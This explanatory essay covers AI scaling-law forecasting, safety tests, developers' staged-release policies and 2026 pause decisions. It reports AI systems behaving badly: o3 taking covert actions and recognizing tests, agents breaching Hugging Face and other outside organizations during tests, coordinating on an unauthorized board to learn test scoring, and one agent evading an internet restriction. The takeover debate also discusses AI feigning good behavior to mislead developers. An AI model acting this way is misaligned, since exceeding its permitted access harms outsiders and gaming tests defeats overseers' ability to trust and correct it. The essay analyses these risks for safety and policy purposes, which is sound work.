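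Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times the compute, a developer should train a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much text. A training run takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, and their work led to the rule of thumb D = 20N.

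DeepMind then tested what it had learned from smaller models by training a full-size one, Chinchilla. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, and was trained on four times as much text with the same compute budget. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Other large models of the time had also been trained on too little text for their size.

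Researchers still disagree about what went wrong in 2020. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of training, which favored large models trained briefly. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song argued in 2024 that much of the difference came from not counting the parameters that encode words, which make up a large share of a small model. On either account, the pilots measured the loss correctly but differed from the full-size run in a way that affected the decision.

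### What the loss leaves out

Loss is still predictable from smaller models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the power law as holding over many orders of magnitude, but researchers are still debating why. One popular idea is that the training text itself contains similar power laws. Without a settled explanation, a developer can't calculate where the loss curve will depart from the power law, as an engineer can calculate the heat in a tank. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the law as a description only of the range researchers have measured.

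GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, shows that a model can perform as well as smaller models predict and still disappoint. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's compute, matched or exceeded that trend. But Josh You, an analyst at the research institute Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic. Pilot runs can forecast what a model will do, but its value also depends on what competitors sell, which is a market uncertainty.

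Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the system it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster of chips was big enough, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several. A small run that fits in one cluster can't reveal the faults that come from linking several.

### How much developers spend on finding out

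Each small run used to predict a larger model's loss takes little compute, but developers have many other questions to answer before a final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the estimated cost of the runs that produced released models with total R&D compute spending.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
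|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released, so not all of it went to pilots. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough guess that training one video model cost between $5 million and $51 million. The OpenAI figure relies on press reports of investor documents, and Epoch AI warns that these included projections for the last quarter of the year.

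OpenAI's spending is the reverse of the two-stage example, where the first stage cost a tenth as much as the second. If all this research served one model, being able to stop before the final run would save little, because nine-tenths of the money would already be spent. But the research covers many ideas, and the company can drop each one separately, usually before testing it at a large scale.

OpenAI's research budget has kept growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company split its compute about evenly between research and development and running models for customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount.

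The cost of experiments can also determine how large the final run is. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) distinguishes *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text, from *post-training*, in which it learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Until late 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New post-training methods then let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

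OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, inferring from outside the company, thinks OpenAI chose a smaller one because the methods needed a lot of testing, and tests on a large model take more time and compute. It thinks OpenAI didn't have the time because rivals were ahead in coding. Epoch AI expected the use of a smaller model to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

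Developers cannot use a scaling law for predicting text to forecast how much a model will gain from practice at solving problems, so they need new pilots to estimate that gain.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers can't tell from a forecast of a model's loss which tasks it will be able to do. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero at adding three-digit numbers, but the version with 13 billion did much better.

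Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others, its score is that probability to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
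|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement can look like a sudden ability when a test gives no credit for partly correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, both of this kind. When they gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the improvement was smooth.

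This helps forecasters, but it doesn't make the jumps harmless. A ten-step cyberattack works only if every step does, so the success rate for the whole task (the right column) may be the one that matters. It is sensible to forecast the success rate per step (the left column) first, but small errors in that forecast become large errors in the forecast for the whole task. If the forecast is 95 percent per step, give or take three points, the chance that all ten steps succeed could be anywhere between 43 and 82 percent.

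Even with partial credit, scores don't improve smoothly on every task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on some tasks performance starts to improve only when the loss falls below a certain level. A developer who knows that level can use a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach it. But finding the level requires training a model past it, and according to the paper, earlier trends may not apply to larger models.

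Developers have had mixed results with forecasts of particular abilities. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast its average success on a set of programming problems, and the forecast was good. Another task was to judge whether a bet had been worth taking given the odds, regardless of whether the person won. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models a little extra training on a task to bring out the ability early. In some cases this correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would have it. That is a much smaller difference in compute than the ten-thousandfold one in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

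Small tests can miss rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 100,000, a test with 1,000 questions has only about a 1 percent chance of catching it, but ten million questions from the public will produce about 100 such answers. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured the probability of a bad answer to each test question, even when it was tiny, and used the highest probabilities to estimate the highest in a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times more questions than they had tested, including for help with dangerous chemicals. The method forecasts only heavier use of the same model, so it can't predict how a larger one will behave. It also needs test questions that resemble the ones people will ask.

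### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a reactor, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that training meant to discourage *covert actions*, such as deliberately withholding information that matters for a task, cut the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

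The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they did so more often after the training. Covert actions became more frequent when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and less frequent when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing tests, and the rate of covert actions in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4 percent.

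Joe Needham and colleagues measured the skill directly that year by asking models to tell tests apart from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

A safety test becomes less accurate if dangerous models recognize it and behave well. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, every safe model passes, and the test catches 90 percent of dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well, the test catches only 45 percent of them, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to 12 percent. If larger models are better at recognizing tests, the same test becomes less accurate at each stage.

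Developers can make tests more realistic, or study a model's internal workings for signs that it has noticed it is being tested. Neither approach is certain to work, and a company that trains a model until it stops mentioning tests can't easily tell whether the model has also stopped noticing them.

### Does the first attempt have to succeed?

The highest-stakes dispute is about an AI system that could overpower humanity. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try."

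One argument is that people can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Developers can learn a lot from weak systems, but a failure by a system able to kill everyone would leave nobody to correct it. Developers therefore have to train systems at a safe level of ability, and the resulting good behavior has to carry over to a dangerous level that nobody has tested.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that a weak AI system will reveal the problems of a powerful one. A powerful system has options that a weak one lacks, and some problems appear only then. For example, a system may behave well in order to mislead its developers. If this problem emerged about midway through the sequence, he reasons, about half of the others would first appear after it, when developers could no longer trust the system's behavior. He also expects abilities to grow quickly enough to break several safeguards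 at once. His example is human evolution, in which people were selected for having children but later invented contraception. He thinks a century with unlimited retries would be enough to learn how to make powerful AI safe.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares repeated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare testing a weak AI to making a coworker the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether he could be trusted with a country. The townspeople can still overpower him, so his good behavior there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

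Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied to the 2022 essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that there will be only one critical attempt, but argues that people can learn a lot before it. Researchers can produce deception in weaker systems and study it. If they solve it, they can see the problems it would have hidden. He also thinks a sharp shift is unlikely, because developers keep training their models as abilities gradually increase. Training would change a model that hid its abilities to wait for a better moment, because the model would score badly. Christiano compares training to animal breeding, where people choose the traits they want, rather than to evolution. He expects careful breeding for friendliness to keep working until abilities were far beyond human ones.

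Christiano does concede that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time. He also agrees that a takeover could be abrupt and that weak and strong systems may be only a few years apart. In his view, having only one critical attempt makes the problem much harder for institutions than for science.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher's response to the book, argues that progress has been continuous, so there is more than one chance to get safety right, and that accidents will grow in size well before any could be fatal to humanity. It adds that people defending themselves will also have better AI. OpenAI made a similar case for *iterative deployment*, releasing a series of gradually stronger models to learn from their use. In 2025, it described the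 first human-level system as one point in such a series, no longer as a single moment to prepare for.

Yudkowsky's side answers that a gradual path doesn't remove the gap, because people still have to apply lessons from failures they could observe to one they could not survive. A commenter on the essay gave an example in which systems above some level of ability can reliably hide bad intentions, but a takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study deceptive systems only below the first level, and those systems may differ from the ones they need to understand.

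### A ladder in the dark

According to the essay, the book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a greater reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. This is the earlier model of an unknown limit with no alarm, in which small steps don't help. The gradual view assumes that an alarm sounds near the top, which would make small steps useful.

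Both sides therefore have reason to care whether the alarm works. In the earlier example, silence at a high level made it more likely that the alarm was broken. Similarly, a more capable model may do well on a safety test because it recognizes the test, so its good results may be weaker evidence of safety than a less capable model's.

Some evidence would favor the gradual view:

- Developers publish forecasts of dangerous abilities and misbehavior before each large run, and the forecasts prove accurate over several generations.
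- Failure rates in tests match the rates that developers later find in real use, including for models that are good at recognizing tests.
- Researchers secretly train some models to deceive, and other teams keep catching them as the models become more capable.

The opposite results would favor Yudkowsky's view, especially if a safety method that had worked for several generations suddenly failed at the next. The essay acknowledges that a major change in how developers build AI would also favor his view, because lessons from current models would carry over less well. MFG Chemical had the same problem when it changed the recipe between its pilot batches and its first full batch.

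Early accidents are weaker evidence for the gradual view than they seem. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' computers during tests, as the next section describes. The gradual view predicted visible failures like these, but Yudkowsky's side also expects clumsy systems to fail visibly, and worries about later systems that don't. The accidents would be better evidence if developers used them to fix the underlying cause and the fix still worked in stronger models.

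Some critics want developers to reach near-zero failure rates on today's safety tests before building anything more capable, which would give developers a clear rule for whether to proceed. But training against a test can also teach a model to misbehave in ways the test doesn't detect, as *AGI Ruin* warns, so developers would need a second set of tests that they never used in training.

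## How do AI developers stage their work, and what harm have the stages done?

A company that builds a large AI model trains it, tests it, lets its own staff use it and then releases it. The company can stop after any of these steps. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first written rules for such decisions in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy institute GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar rules, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

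Most of these rules use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said stricter safeguards apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use biological or chemical weapons. Finding that a model has reached a threshold is like getting bad news from stage 1. The developer should then stop, or pay for safeguards before continuing.

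### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model unless it had adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its policy ended that promise. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research:

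- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Every rival with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic must then delay until its own are at least as good.

In any other situation, the company may pause but doesn't have to. Stopping now depends mostly on rivals rather than on the model, as it did under the old pledge. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react.

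The threshold for automating research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without AI's help, plausibly because of automation. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document dated the day before had said that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

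Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no rival was close.

### Who decides, and how large is a step?

The table compares Anthropic's policy with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

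| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The company's own review bodies |
| What stops a model | No test result on its own; the company must delay only in the two situations above | "High" ability stops release until safeguards are ready; "Critical" ability also stops development until the company has specified safeguards | Reaching a critical level stops release until reviewers accept the argument that it is safe |
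| When the company checks | A public risk report every three to six months, and an analysis of any much more capable release | Before release, and when abilities rise substantially | Regularly, with an alert set below each critical level |

Under all three frameworks, the company judges its own model. Anthropic's closest equivalent to a drug trial's independent board is an outside reviewer. The reviewer can read an almost complete risk report and publish criticism of it, but can't block a decision. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that rivals create anyway, its board and an independent trust must also approve the decision.

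OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all once tied testing to growth in *effective compute*, which is compute adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI's first draft, in 2023, called for new tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind aimed for tests at every sixfold increase, and Anthropic at every fourfold increase. Anthropic also wanted its tests to show that a model was at least a sixfold increase away from danger. In a review of its first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to show this and that it had no technique for predicting such a margin with confidence.

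Anthropic now reports on a calendar schedule, so the steps between reports can get larger when progress speeds up. In an example from its policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, and would grow 81-fold if progress were twice as fast. Over six months between reports, it could then grow ninefold instead of threefold. Google DeepMind's alerts have a similar weakness, because a model could pass both the alert and the critical level in one large step.

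Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that abilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the threshold, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Reaching the threshold led to a short, partial pause and more safeguards, but the project continued.

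### When the tests did the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. (An *agent* is a model that uses tools to work through a task on its own.) OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

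METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organizations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Google and Meta have also disclosed models that took unplanned or forbidden actions during testing. It says the consequences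 of all these cases have not been significant so far.

These tests were meant to show what the models could do before the public could use them, but part of the harm fell on outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Rules that apply only at release could not have prevented the damage, because it happened earlier. The Chemical Safety Board avoided this problem by containing its tests of T2's recipe.

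Both companies also learned of the harm late, and a funder can stop after a bad stage only if it knows the result. Anthropic disclosed its incidents about three months after they began, and OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended.

The next decision depends on the cause. If the fault lay in the setup, repairing it may be enough. If the models tend to go beyond their instructions, a stronger model may defeat the repaired setup too. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the setup was the best explanation. The OpenAI case suggests that both causes can be present, since the isolation failed and the agents then used the opening to attack an outside company.

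### The stops that followed

| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 |
| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
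| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Still in force on November 30 |

OpenAI's September pause came less than a month after the company had restarted its largest run. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, the August pause had not fixed the whole problem.

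The shelved release is the clearest case of a stage working as intended. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, internal tests before the public had the model showed that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. OpenAI also proposed in September that developers should have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before continuing a large training run.

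Anthropic's stops in November did not follow a new incident. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems and will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. In October it had agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

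Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If each model helps to build the next, a 14-day wait limits a developer to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six and a 90-day wait to four. The wait slows development only slightly while a generation takes many months, but it would matter much more if AI shortened that time to weeks. This speed limit is simpler than the adaptive cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo analyze, because it doesn't change as evidence arrives.

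Outsiders can't easily check these stops. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that only Anthropic's own documents show when training was due to start, and that only Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company also decides which research counts as improving abilities, which must wait 14 days, and which counts as safety research, which need not. Tech Trenches does believe the company delayed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

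Amodei's proposed law would address part of this problem. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally, and regulators could block either stage before it could do harm.

### What slower steps might buy

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what slowing down might achieve. The economist Li Gan models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every mental task. The danger of losing control of AI, per month, is

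**λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S).**

F is the AI's ability and Ḟ is how fast it rises. The term with h is the state hazard of having such a model, and the term with k is the step hazard of making a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. H is the monthly danger added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It supposes that the period would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which makes H about 1.39. It also supposes that strict risk limits would cut that probability to about 40 percent. Gan treats those limits as a one-year pause at the start and calculates that, to produce this reduction, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger, a figure nobody has measured.

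The same equation shows how much depends on it.

| Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe after a one-year pause |
|---|---|
| Twice Gan's figure | 17% |
| Gan's figure | 40% |
| Half | 57% |
| Zero | 76% |

If safety research achieves nothing, the pause slightly increases the danger, because the existing model remains a hazard during it. With Gan's figure, a six-week industry-wide pause would lower the probability from 75 to about 71 percent.

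In Gan's best-known result, the developer instead puts all computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest also goes to safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose all of the services they would have had in the first two years and 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

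This plan keeps the monthly danger from each of three companies below a ceiling of about 1.6 percent only if the productivity of safety research is at least 69 percent of Gan's figure. If it is below 57 percent, no plan can keep to the ceiling without delaying some advance by more than a year. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous. Reducing the danger that much takes at least 17.2 months at Gan's figure, even with all computing power devoted to safety, and 17.2 months is 57 percent of the 30 months the schedule allows.

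Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5 to 10 percent. If the starting risk were only 5 percent, the same plan would lower it to about 0.3 percent, but customers would still lose 13 percent of their services. The model assumes that the danger ends once the most capable AI exists. If it continued afterward, these probabilities would be too low.

In this kind of model, a developer can also improve safety without slowing down. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a developer takes computing power from its customers and leaves its research schedule unchanged. This lowers the probability from 75 to 51 percent, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would receive during the 18 months.

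### The case against slowing

The usual objection is that rivals would continue. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing developers that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the danger they create. In the model, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. A common limit on their research would extend that to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4 percent. If one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit. These figures don't measure how strong the rivalry really is, because Gan set its strength to reproduce an assumed level of research spending.

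This objection is a better argument for common rules than for carrying on, and every developer could use it as an excuse. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work for weeks without waiting for the other. This shows that one company can pause briefly on its own, but not how much it would lose by pausing for a year. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, requires controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger in other ways.

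Amodei fears that a full halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's own attempt to lead encourages others to race, and doubts that careful work with moderate caution will be enough.

Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei expects AI to speed up the search for treatments. Gan's services are only a rough proxy for such benefits, and Gan doesn't combine lost services and lower risk into a single figure. Someone who is ill now could reasonably weigh a 30-month wait differently from someone thinking mainly about future generations.

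Finally, a pause can reduce learning. Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests protected outsiders, but the company learned less about what its models could do. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety progress needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. Safety research may also be more productive once stronger models are available to study, but waiting for them leaves the earlier steps less protected. Developers can avoid part of this loss by pausing the training of stronger models while they keep studying the ones they have.
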